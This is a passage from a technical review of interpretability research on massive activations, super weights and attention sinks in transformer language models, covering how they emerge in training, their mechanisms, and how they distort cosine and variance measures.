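Shangwen Sun and colleagues describe the self-attention of delimiters as independent of the preceding text, but they give no measurements for this part of their account. Their description is hard to reconcile with Llama 2 7B, where only the first full stop or newline has massive activations. Oh and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in Mistral-7B. In their example, the first full stop had massive activations and the opening word did not. When they put a BOS token at the start, BOS acquired massive activations and the full stop lost them. When they instead inserted BOS after the full stop, both tokens had them. An earlier token with massive activations can therefore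 prevent a later delimiter from acquiring them, and BOS can acquire them without being first.

### A single emergence layer

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, and the step-up block in Qwen3 8B and 14B is also in layer 7. They attribute the effect to the layer's feed-forward block and the RMSNorm before it.

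Up to layer 6, RMSNorm gives the first token and later tokens outputs of similar length. At layer 7 the first token's output is much longer, and more of its squared length lies in the dimensions with the largest learned scales. To follow the state through the feed-forward block, Shi and colleagues compute its concentration,

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left( \frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2} \right)^2,$$

which is 1 when a single entry holds all the length and $1/d$ when all entries are equally large. The difference in concentration between the first token and the others peaks at layer 7 after all three matrices of the block. They conclude that the feed-forward block is the main driver and that RMSNorm regulates how large the values become.

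This account is largely compatible with the quadratic amplifier. Shangwen Sun and colleagues fold the learned scales into the weight matrices that follow, so an effect that Shi and colleagues attribute to RMSNorm becomes part of $U_k$. The claim that a single layer is responsible applies less generally, since Qwen2.5 7B has step-up blocks in layers 4 and 5, and the values in Falcon-2-11B rise in several steps.

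### A single gating channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, argue that the near-linear gate describes most models poorly. They measured the cosine and length ratio between SiLU's input and output for first tokens in six models. Values close to 1 for both would support the approximation. The table also lists the single input dimension that they believe controls the effect in each model, which they call the massive activation gating channel.

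| Model | Layer | Gating dimension | Sign needed | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 0.23 | 0.16 |

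Mao and colleagues consider the approximation roughly valid only for Llama 2 7B. They discovered the gating channel by feeding random five-token sequences to Llama-3.2-1B. In one sequence, the first token entered the layer 2 feed-forward block with a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, while all its other entries were below 2 in magnitude. The four later tokens had values between −0.76 and 1.03 in that dimension, and none acquired massive activations.

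They then gave the block artificial inputs, drawing every entry at random from a distribution that occasionally yields very large values and swapping the largest value into dimension 894. The output had massive activations, but not when they put the largest value in dimension 0 or 1742 instead. Larger values in dimension 894 produced larger outputs, from about 40 to about 400.

Their mathematical explanation lets one input entry, $x$, in dimension $c$ grow without limit while the others stay fixed. For large positive $x$, SiLU passes the units with a positive weight on $c$ almost unchanged and shuts off those with a negative weight. The output then approaches

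$$\mathbf{y} \approx x^2 \sum_{i:\, g_{ic} > 0} g_{ic}\, u_{ic}\, \mathbf{w}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. In Llama-3.2-1B, unit 1417 accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients (after scaling the columns to unit length), and its column is itself concentrated in the massive dimensions. In the other five models, two or three units with similar columns share this role.

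This result is also quadratic. If the trigger direction $\mathbf{s}$ points along a single coordinate $c$, then $(\mathbf{s} \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$ equals $x^2$ and the two formulas agree. The cosines in the table are also weaker evidence against the near-linear gate than they seem, because they describe the gate across thousands of units, while the massive activations depend on only a few. SiLU can be nearly linear for those few while it suppresses most of the others. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how the gate behaves as a whole and whether one input dimension is enough to describe the trigger.

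Mao and colleagues tested the second point by overwriting dimension 894 of the first token in ten sentences and measuring the average share of attention the token received in the next layer. Without this change, the dimension averaged 8.81 and the share was 0.89. The share stayed near 0.89 for all values down to −2.5, then fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below. The massive activations were present when the dimension was set to +25 and absent when it was set to −25.

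A sufficiently negative value can thus switch the effect off. But the share did not change at zero either, even though values near zero are ordinary for tokens without massive activations. Mao and colleagues say that massive activations remain throughout the upper range. If so, the rest of the first token's state must also help to trigger them. They acknowledge that some models may need an account with several channels, and their analysis does not cover mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative feed-forward blocks per layer.

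### Massive weights and super weights

Oh and colleagues started from the weights instead. They fed in a BOS token, picked the $k$ largest entries of the intermediate state, and called the corresponding rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ massive weights. For $k = 5$ in Llama-3-8B, these rows contain 40,960 numbers, about 0.0005 percent of the model.

They either zeroed these rows or kept only these rows and zeroed the rest of the same two matrices. The perplexities below are averages over three text collections, and the accuracies over five tasks.

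| Model | Perplexity: unchanged | Five rows zeroed | Only five rows kept | Accuracy: unchanged | Five rows zeroed | Only five rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 | 123 | 21.0 | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

The most important contribution of this one feed-forward block seems to be the massive activations, whose source is preserved when five rows are kept. The experiment is too narrow to support the inference by Oh and colleagues that pre-training concentrates on the massive weights. Both changes affect only one layer and leave all others intact, so they reveal little about where the rest of the model's knowledge lies.

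The effect also depends on the architecture. Completely removing $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ from the chosen layer caused no noticeable loss in the Gemma-2 models, which normalise each block's output as well as its input.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single parameter can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such a parameter a super weight, and Apple calls the corresponding extreme values "super activations". A super weight is an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ in an early layer. In the formula for the eigenvalue above, it is the factor $w_{ki}$, while the massive weights supply $a$ and $b$. Setting any of the three to zero removes the unit's contribution to dimension $k$, so super weights and massive weights are probably part of the same mechanism.

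A weight's size is not enough to identify it as a super weight. In tests on ten models, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found that zeroing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weight (1.20) exceeds that of OLMo-1B (0.83), which does depend on its super weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B could still have a small set of critical weights. Mao and colleagues found three units in that model that contribute to the effect together, so removing one weight might leave enough of the effect in place.

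Mixture-of-experts models have a similar concentration. In Mixtral-8x7B, Oh and colleagues found that the router, which chooses the experts for each token, sends BOS almost entirely to one expert at the layer with the massive weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a few experts with extreme outputs from $W_{\text{down}}$. Removing three such experts, out of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text.

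### How massive activations develop during training

None of these analyses of finished models explains why training produces the weights. The phenomenon does not require a large model. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports similar peaks in the residual stream of transformers with one to three layers, trained on an artificial task.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked how massive activations develop during training, using their own small models and released Pythia checkpoints. Activations in small models rarely reach an absolute value of 100, so the paper defines the massive activation as the largest entry at the most extreme token, measured in the layer where it most exceeds the median. Some of the results therefore concern values that the definition used so far would exclude.

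Which dimensions become massive is partly random. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no overlap in their three largest dimensions: 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. A list of massive dimensions from one run therefore can't be reused for another, even with the same architecture and data. Within a run, the dimensions settle early. In the first run, the final three ranked highest from about step 4,000 of 143,000 onward.

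The optimiser Adam may explain why the extreme values lie in single coordinates rather than in directions that mix many. Adam rescales the update of each weight separately, which makes individual coordinates special. McClendon and colleagues cite 2023 work by Elhage and colleagues, who ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as causes and pointed to Adam.

After they emerge, the values grow until weight decay balances the growth. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. If $m$ is the size of the massive activation, $\delta$ the decay coefficient and $\eta$ the learning rate, the model that McClendon and colleagues propose amounts to

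$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx \eta \left( \frac{c}{m} - \delta m \right), \qquad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\delta}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first term is the optimiser's push for a larger value, which weakens as $m$ grows. Dividing the decay coefficient by four should double the peak. In a sweep over decay coefficients in a model with 51 million parameters, the peak scaled roughly as $\delta^{-1/2}$, and stronger decay brought it forward. Without decay, no peak occurred during the run. They chose the $c/m$ term to fit this sweep, so the square root is not an independent prediction. However, the same equation implies growth in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ while decay is negligible, and they observed such growth in the weights that write the massive activation.

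Shangwen Sun and colleagues found an effect in the same direction at a much larger scale. In their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation was 3,818 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 12,275 without weight decay. Perplexity was slightly worse without decay, at 10.4 instead of 10.1, so the larger activation did not improve prediction. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and perplexity to 9.5. This result is consistent with the largest activation declining late in training, but two end points are not enough to show that it does.

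The decline is harder to explain than the growth. In the 51-million-parameter model, the massive activation fell while the weights that write it continued to grow, from a combined length of 10.8 to 11.5. McClendon and colleagues could not determine why the activation per unit of weight length dropped from 4.2 to 3.2. They did find that decay affects the overall scale. When they continued training from near the peak at a constant learning rate, the median activation fell by 11 percent with decay and kept rising without it. The massive activation itself only levelled off.

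The ratio of the largest entry to the median can hide this decline. The ratio follows a five-parameter curve that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted to 188 layers of Pythia models in 2025. In one layer of the small model, the ratio kept rising to about 400 after the massive activation had begun to shrink, because the median shrank faster.

Training also counteracts direct changes to these values. McClendon and colleagues set the weights that write the largest dimension to zero, and further training rebuilt it. When they doubled those weights during the declining phase, training brought the value back down. Scaling 16 large dimensions together produced a similar correction for the same change in the hidden state's overall length, so training seems to regulate the length of the whole vector rather than any single entry. This may be because a long hidden state reduces the gradient that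 reaches the token, which the next section discusses.

In the final stage, the extreme token's hidden state becomes concentrated in a few dimensions. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410m's training, the three largest dimensions' share of the token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent, mainly because the smaller dimensions shrank. It is not known why some large dimensions survive and others collapse. After Adam's rescaling, the updates that maintain the large dimensions are strong enough to withstand weight decay, but they are about equally strong for dimensions that later collapse.

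## How attention sinks let a head do nothing, and whether massive activations cause them

Because softmax weights always sum to one, an attention head must output a weighted average of value vectors at every position, even when it has nothing to contribute. A head that matches closing brackets with opening ones, for instance, has nothing to match at most positions. It can still keep its output small by putting most of its weight on an attention sink whose value vector is close to zero.

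Suppose a query can attend to 100 keys. One of them, the sink, has a score (or logit) of 8, and the other 99 have a score of 0. The sink's weight is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 99} \approx \frac{2981}{3080} \approx 0.97.$$

The other 99 tokens share the remaining 3 percent of the attention. If their value vectors have length 1, their combined contribution has a length of at most about 0.03. A sink value vector of length 0.05 adds about 0.05, so the head's output has a length of at most 0.08 and hardly changes the hidden state, making the head a no-op. Without the sink, the head would output the plain average of the 99 value vectors, which can have a length of up to 1.

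The head can still respond when something relevant appears. If one of the 99 tokens has a score of 12 instead of 0, it gets 98 percent of the weight and the sink gets 2 percent. The sink's score acts as a threshold that a relevant token has to exceed. But the threshold depends on the length of the text. With 4,096 keys instead of 100, a sink with a score of 8 gets only 42 percent of the weight, because thousands of small terms add up in the denominator.

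### The sink score

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual measure of how common sinks are in a model. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, they average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and all later tokens, and then count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right].$$

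Here $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The score is the share of heads that have a sink at token $k$, usually the first token. Gu and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. A head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would give the first one an average of 0.07, so the threshold is about four times the even share. The choice of $\epsilon$ has no deeper justification. Scores are comparable only for the same $T$, because the score tends to fall as texts get longer.

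Gu and colleagues computed the score for ordinary text, for random tokens, and for a single token repeated 64 times:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Random tokens also produce sinks, so sinks do not depend on meaningful text. They occur in models as small as Pythia-14M, and instruction tuning changes the score little in most of the models tested. The last column contains zeros because, when all tokens are identical, every position averages identical value vectors, so every hidden state equals the first one. All positions then have massive activations, and none stands out enough to draw the attention. This does not happen in GPT-2 because it adds a different learned vector at each position.

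A sink score doesn't take value vectors into account, so a high score doesn't establish that a head does nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends looking for tokens that have both a high attention weight and a short value vector. These can include punctuation marks and other tokens with little meaning, which a score for the first token alone misses.

### Why sink values are small and sink keys stand out

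Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's hidden state is far longer than those of other tokens from layer 2 onward, while its keys and values are much shorter than average. The hidden state's length does not affect the keys and values because RMSNorm passes on only its direction.

In Llama 2 7B, where $d = 4{,}096$, RMSNorm rescales the states of both massive tokens to length 64. If each pair of values given earlier belongs to one token, 2,622 and 1,547 become 55.1 and 32.5, while 802 and 477 become 55.0 and 32.7. A typical other entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004 in the first state and 0.014 in the second. The two states differ threefold in length before normalization, but they enter the attention block as nearly the same vector, with two large entries and the rest close to zero. Mingjie Sun and colleagues observed such vectors at the input to layer 3 of this model.

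A matrix multiplied by a vector with two large entries gives a combination of just two of its columns. For massive dimensions $c_1$ and $c_2$, the key is

$$\mathbf{k}_{\text{sink}} = W_K \tilde{\mathbf{h}} \approx \tilde{h}_{c_1} W_K^{(c_1)} + \tilde{h}_{c_2} W_K^{(c_2)},$$

where $W_K^{(c)}$ is column $c$ of the head's key matrix. Shangwen Sun and colleagues point out that such keys barely vary between texts and occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's key space. Their formula leaves out the rotation that Llama models apply to queries and keys according to position, so two sinks at different positions have keys that are similar before this rotation but not identical after it. The same reasoning applies to the value matrix. To make a sink's value vector short, training only has to keep the corresponding two columns small or let them cancel, which leaves the values of ordinary tokens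 mostly untouched. The input also stays stable with depth, since Shi and colleagues found that massive tokens keep nearly the same direction in later layers.

Whether a head has a sink depends on its queries. A score depends on the cosine between query and key as well as on their lengths, so a short key can score higher than a long one if it is better aligned with the query. With a query of length 10, a key of length 3 at a cosine of 0.8 scores 24, while a key of length 12 at a cosine of 0.1 scores 12. Gu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 8B, where the first key is short but closely aligned with the queries of later tokens. In Llama 2 7B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the average scores of massive tokens are slightly positive and that many scores between ordinary tokens are negative. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 1 and −7 produce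 the same weights as the 8 and 0 in the example above.

According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, the queries in sink heads lie closer to the sink key than to the ordinary keys. In other heads, the queries are about equally far from both, and attention depends more on the content of the tokens. If so, a head should need enough dimensions to keep the sink key apart from the ordinary keys. The researchers tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models with different head sizes. The sink score rose steadily from 4.1 percent with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0 percent with 128. Larger heads also improved prediction, so part of the increase may reflect a better model.

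The value vectors of sink tokens are small but not zero. Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through Llama 2 7B and split the attention output into the part from the two massive tokens, "Summer" and the first full stop, and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly the same at every position and similar for other prompts, so they describe it as a bias that the head adds to each token. A head that attends mostly to a sink may therefore still add a small constant, and it "does nothing" in the sense that this constant carries no information about the text.

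### What sinks are for

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named attention sinks, explains them as a place for leftover attention. Its evidence comes from streaming, where a model reads a text too long for its memory and keeps the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Accuracy is poor once the first tokens drop out of this window, because heads lose their sink. In the worked example, removing the sink shrinks the softmax denominator from 3,080 to 99, so every other weight grows about 31-fold, and a head that had added almost nothing to the residual stream now adds the average of 99 value vectors. The paper's remedy, StreamingLLM, also keeps the keys and values of the first few tokens.

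The paper tests this explanation by comparing two models with 160 million parameters, both trained for 143,000 steps under the same conditions, except that every training text for one model began with a dedicated sink token. Their training losses were similar. When streaming, the ordinary model needed several initial tokens to keep its perplexity stable, while the other needed only its sink token, which received the leftover attention. Gu and colleagues tested the role of the sum constraint more directly by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight without dividing by the total. Sinks did not emerge in sigmoid models with up to 1 billion parameters.

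*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports that a head can be dormant on some inputs and active on others. In Llama 2 7B, head 26 of layer 16 is dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends mostly to the sink, but active on computer code from GitHub. A head that looks dormant on one data set may therefore have a function on other inputs.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) found the same switch within single texts. Induction heads search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. On ordinary text, three such heads in GPT-2 gave between 79 and 97 percent of their attention to BOS. Li then gave the heads BOS followed by a random sequence repeated once. They stayed on BOS during the first copy, where there was nothing to find, but put 84 to 93 percent of their attention on the matching positions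 during the second. Sinks seem to act as a gate controlled by the text, which is also why Shangwen Sun and colleagues found far fewer of them in models with an explicit gate computed from the current hidden state.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues for a third explanation, that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging makes their hidden states more alike. If each layer replaced a token's state with the average of itself and a neighbour's state that stayed fixed, the difference between the two would halve at every layer and fall below a thousandth of the original after ten. Residual connections make this effect much weaker in real models, but it still occurs in deep models that read long texts. A head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink adds almost no mixing.

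The test in that paper changes the second token's input representation and tracks the effect on all other tokens through the layers, with and without a sink token at the start. The change spreads less when the sink is present, as the explanation predicts. The comparison can't completely isolate mixing, because removing the sink token from a model that learned to rely on it also puts the model in an unfamiliar state. The paper notes that training with BOS always in first position changes how a model forms its sinks.

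*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) attributes different effects to the two phenomena. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens. For example, if a delimiter's hidden state has length 1,000, an attention update of length 1 hardly changes its direction. The first token receives no information from later tokens anyway, so when it is the sink, massive activations can only limit mixing from it to the later tokens.

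The paper's intervention shows that attention sinks can occur without massive activations. With massive activations completely suppressed, setting the sink token's value vector to zero could restore the sinks. A sink apparently requires a token that the head can attend to without changing its output much. Massive activations provide one by keeping the token's value vector small and constant, but zeroing the vector also works.

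Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose that sinks also help heads concentrate on nearby tokens, since a head can put attention that would otherwise go to distant text on the first token. They trained models only on predictions far into a text, so every prediction that counted had plenty of context. The sink score fell from 46.0 to 13.0 percent when predictions before position 1,024 did not count, and to 1.2 percent when those before position 2,048 did not count. Attention weights in these models still had to sum to one, so that constraint can't be enough to produce sinks by itself, and a head must also often need somewhere to put unneeded attention.

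These explanations are largely compatible with one another, but not with the view that the sink is a staging area, where the model stores information to collect later. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a continuing dispute between researchers who hold this view and others who see the sink as a null position. The causal mask rules out the staging-area view for the first token, since no other token can affect its hidden state. A delimiter could in principle hold a summary of the preceding text, but it has little room for one while its massive activations last, because RMSNorm leaves its other entries with very little weight, and replacing the massive entries with their averages did no harm in most models.

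### Evidence that massive activations cause sinks

Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on the tokens that have them. In Llama 2 7B, average attention concentrates on the two tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onward, immediately after those activations appear. In Llama 2 13B, both attention sinks and massive activations occur only at the first token, while in Phi-2 they also occur at delimiters. When the researchers gave a small GPT-2 model a learned key and value for each head to attend to, the model performed equally well without developing massive activations. This suggests that models usually develop massive activations for use in attention.

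Timing and location can't show which phenomenon causes the other, or whether a third factor causes both. Interventions on a trained model are more informative. Li set the three largest massive dimensions of three models to zero or to their median for that layer, before and after every layer and at all positions. The results below are from eight texts.

| Model | Attention to BOS before | Attention to BOS after | Loss before | Loss after |
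|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, the sink almost disappeared. Attention from each token to itself and to its predecessor hardly changed, and the freed attention spread over many tokens. Changing three random dimensions did not have this effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sinks remained. Li attributes the difference to architecture, because Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating the entire query and key vectors, while the other two models use LayerNorm and other position schemes. This is plausible for GPT-2, because heads could detect the first token from its unique position vector. But the three models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which component is responsible.

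Li's procedure is blunt because it overwrites the three dimensions at every token, including ordinary tokens where those dimensions may serve other purposes. It more than doubled GPT-2's loss, whereas Owen and colleagues found no change in perplexity when they zeroed the model's massive activations at one layer. Sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia might also depend on large dimensions outside the top three. The Llama result is therefore good evidence that its sinks depend on the three overwritten dimensions, while the GPT-2 and Pythia results are weaker evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations.

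Because RMSNorm discards length, massive activations can affect attention only by changing the direction of a hidden state. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, intervened on direction alone. Their system transcribes speech from sound and video with a fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B. In one example it had sinks at BOS and at tokens 20 and 21, all with massive activations in the same dimensions and with hidden states pointing almost the same way. They changed the direction of a token's hidden state without changing its length:

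$$\mathbf{h}_i \leftarrow \|\mathbf{h}_i\|\, \frac{\mathbf{h}_j}{\|\mathbf{h}_j\|}.$$

Turning tokens 20 and 21 towards the nearest ordinary tokens removed their sinks and massive activations, and turning the ordinary token 10 towards BOS gave it both.

This is strong evidence that direction matters, but massive activations and sinks appeared and disappeared together, so it does not show that the activations cause the sinks. The BOS direction could produce sinks through the keys and, separately, produce massive activations through the feed-forward block. When Mao and colleagues switched off the first token's massive activations in their test of the gating channel, the token kept about half of its usual attention, which suggests that sinks do not depend entirely on massive activations.

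### Models with sinks but smaller massive activations

If sinks only need a recognisable direction and a cheap value vector, a model trained without massive activations should find another way to make them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the design or the training of their 7-billion-parameter model at a time:

| Change | Sink score | Largest activation | Perplexity |
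|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query-key variant | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Twice the training data | 63.3% | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| 8 dimensions per head | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Training signal only from positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |

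Sandwich normalisation applies a second RMSNorm to the output of each block, so that no block can write an extreme value into the residual stream. The query-key variant normalises only the input to the queries and keys, not the input to the values. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a bounded function that acts on each entry separately, so one large entry can no longer push the others towards zero. This removes the step that turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical vectors.

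All three models kept their sinks and predicted slightly better than the unchanged model, although their largest activations were 7 to 42 times smaller. The DynamicTanh model still used its first token as the sink. Sinks therefore do not require very large activations. However, only the query-key variant clearly falls below the threshold of 100 in the definition of massive activations, because the other two models still reach 520 and 153.

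Shangwen Sun and colleagues take the near-disappearance of massive activations in the query-key variant as confirmation that models create them mainly to influence queries and keys. But in that variant the value vectors are computed from the unnormalised hidden state, so a massive activation could give the sink a very long value vector and make the head add a large output when it should add almost nothing. The model may have avoided massive activations for this reason, even if they would still have helped the keys.

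The last row of the table shows the opposite case, with few sinks and the largest activations. Large activations are therefore not sufficient for sinks either, which agrees with the repeated-token test, where every position had massive activations and none was a sink. Turning off weight decay also changed the two measures in opposite directions, tripling the largest activation but reducing the sink score. Gu and colleagues likewise found more sinks with stronger decay in models of about 60 million parameters. The score rose from 15 percent without decay to 41 percent at a coefficient of 0.5, but very strong decay damaged the models and removed the sinks.

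### The gradient-sink account

Models can form attention sinks without massive activations, which leaves open why ordinary training produces massive activations at all. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that sinks come first during training and cause massive activations, which relieve a pressure the sinks create.

Training adjusts a model by passing gradients backwards through it. A gradient records how a small change in some number would alter the loss. If $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient that arrives at the output of a head at position $t$, the gradient on the value vector of token $s$ is

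$$\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_s} \mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, \mathbf{g}_t.$$

Each later token sends back its gradient in proportion to the attention it paid. Chen and Yao split $\mathbf{g}_t$ into a shared mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and random noise with total variance at most $\sigma^2$. If the noise at different positions is uncorrelated, their bound becomes

$$M_s^2 \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_s} \mathcal{L}\|^2 \;\le\; M_s^2 \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 + \sigma^2 S_s, \qquad M_s = \sum_t a_{ts}, \quad S_s = \sum_t a_{ts}^2.$$

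In a text of 1,000 tokens, a sink with an average weight of 0.9 has $M_s = 900$ and a token with an average weight of 0.001 has $M_s = 1$, so the shared part of the gradient is 900 times larger at the sink. Chen and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. They measured it in Llama-style models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, where the gradients on keys and especially on values peaked sharply at the first token. The gradient on the first token's query is zero, because a softmax over a single score always returns one.

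RMSNorm can reduce this pressure. The gradient that passes back through it shrinks in proportion to the length of the incoming hidden state, since the norm of its derivative is at most

$$\frac{\max_i |\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{h})}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ are the learned scales. A state that is 100 times longer sends back about one hundredth of the gradient. In the measurements, this reduction closely followed the inverse of the state's length, and the total gradient at the first token changed little from layer to layer except in the first. A massive activation could therefore protect a sink token from large gradients. This account also fits the observation by McClendon and colleagues that training seems to regulate the length of a massive token's whole hidden state.

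Chen and Yao predicted that a different way of reducing the gradient would make massive activations less useful. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its own length:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 + C}\, \mathbf{v}.$$

With $C = 1$, V-scale shortens a value vector of length 10 by 1 percent and one of length 0.1 by 99 percent, to 0.001. It also reduces the gradient through the short vector to between 1 and 3 percent of its original size. Because sinks have short value vectors, V-scale affects them most. V-scale is not part of the attention weight calculation.

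At both model sizes, models trained with V-scale kept their sinks, which became slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's hidden states became clearly shorter, mainly because the feed-forward blocks produced smaller values. Validation loss was slightly lower than in the unchanged models.

V-scale therefore confirms that sinks and massive activations can occur separately, but it is weaker evidence about the role of gradients. It also shrinks the sink's already small contribution to the output. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that removing the sink's value vector is enough on its own to restore sinks without massive activations. So V-scale might have reduced the need for massive activations by making attention to the sink change the output less, regardless of its effect on the gradients. Reducing the gradients without changing the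 forward computation would distinguish the two explanations. The evidence is also limited because Chen and Yao used small models and measured the length of whole hidden states instead of single entries.

In a trained Llama-style model, attention sinks depend on the directions that massive activations create, and removing those directions can remove the sinks. But massive activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks in transformers generally, because training can produce sinks with much smaller activations, or extreme activations with few sinks. It is plausible that sinks also drive the growth of massive activations during training, and evidence from small models supports this hypothesis. A change that makes the residual stream easier to analyse can leave the attention pattern unchanged, so a low peak activation doesn't prove that a model has lost its sinks.

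## How cosine similarity and variance measures are distorted

Cosine similarity multiplies the corresponding entries of two hidden states, and variance squares them, so both give a few large entries far more weight than the rest. Outlier dimensions and massive tokens distort these measures in different ways.

### Which dimensions make up the cosine

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel took four early transformers with 768 dimensions each and averaged each dimension's contribution to the cosine, $u_i v_i / (\|\mathbf{u}\| \|\mathbf{v}\|)$, over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. For each model, the table shows the layer with the highest average cosine.

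| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

If all dimensions contributed equally, each would contribute 0.13 percent. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, no dimension contributed more than 10.5 percent.

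A large contribution to the average does no harm by itself. A dimension with nearly the same value at every token raises all cosines by a similar amount, and the differences between pairs can still reflect the other dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top dimensions and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions could explain. With one dimension removed, the figure was 3 percent in the last layer of XLNet and 5 percent in layer 11 of BERT. In the last layer of GPT-2, it was 82 percent with one dimension removed and 23 percent with three. (The published values for removing five dimensions are identical to those for three in every transformer layer, which is probably a copying error.)

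Cosine similarity's dependence on a few dimensions can reverse a finding. In later layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, two occurrences of the same word seemed no more alike than two random words. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five dimensions, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words.

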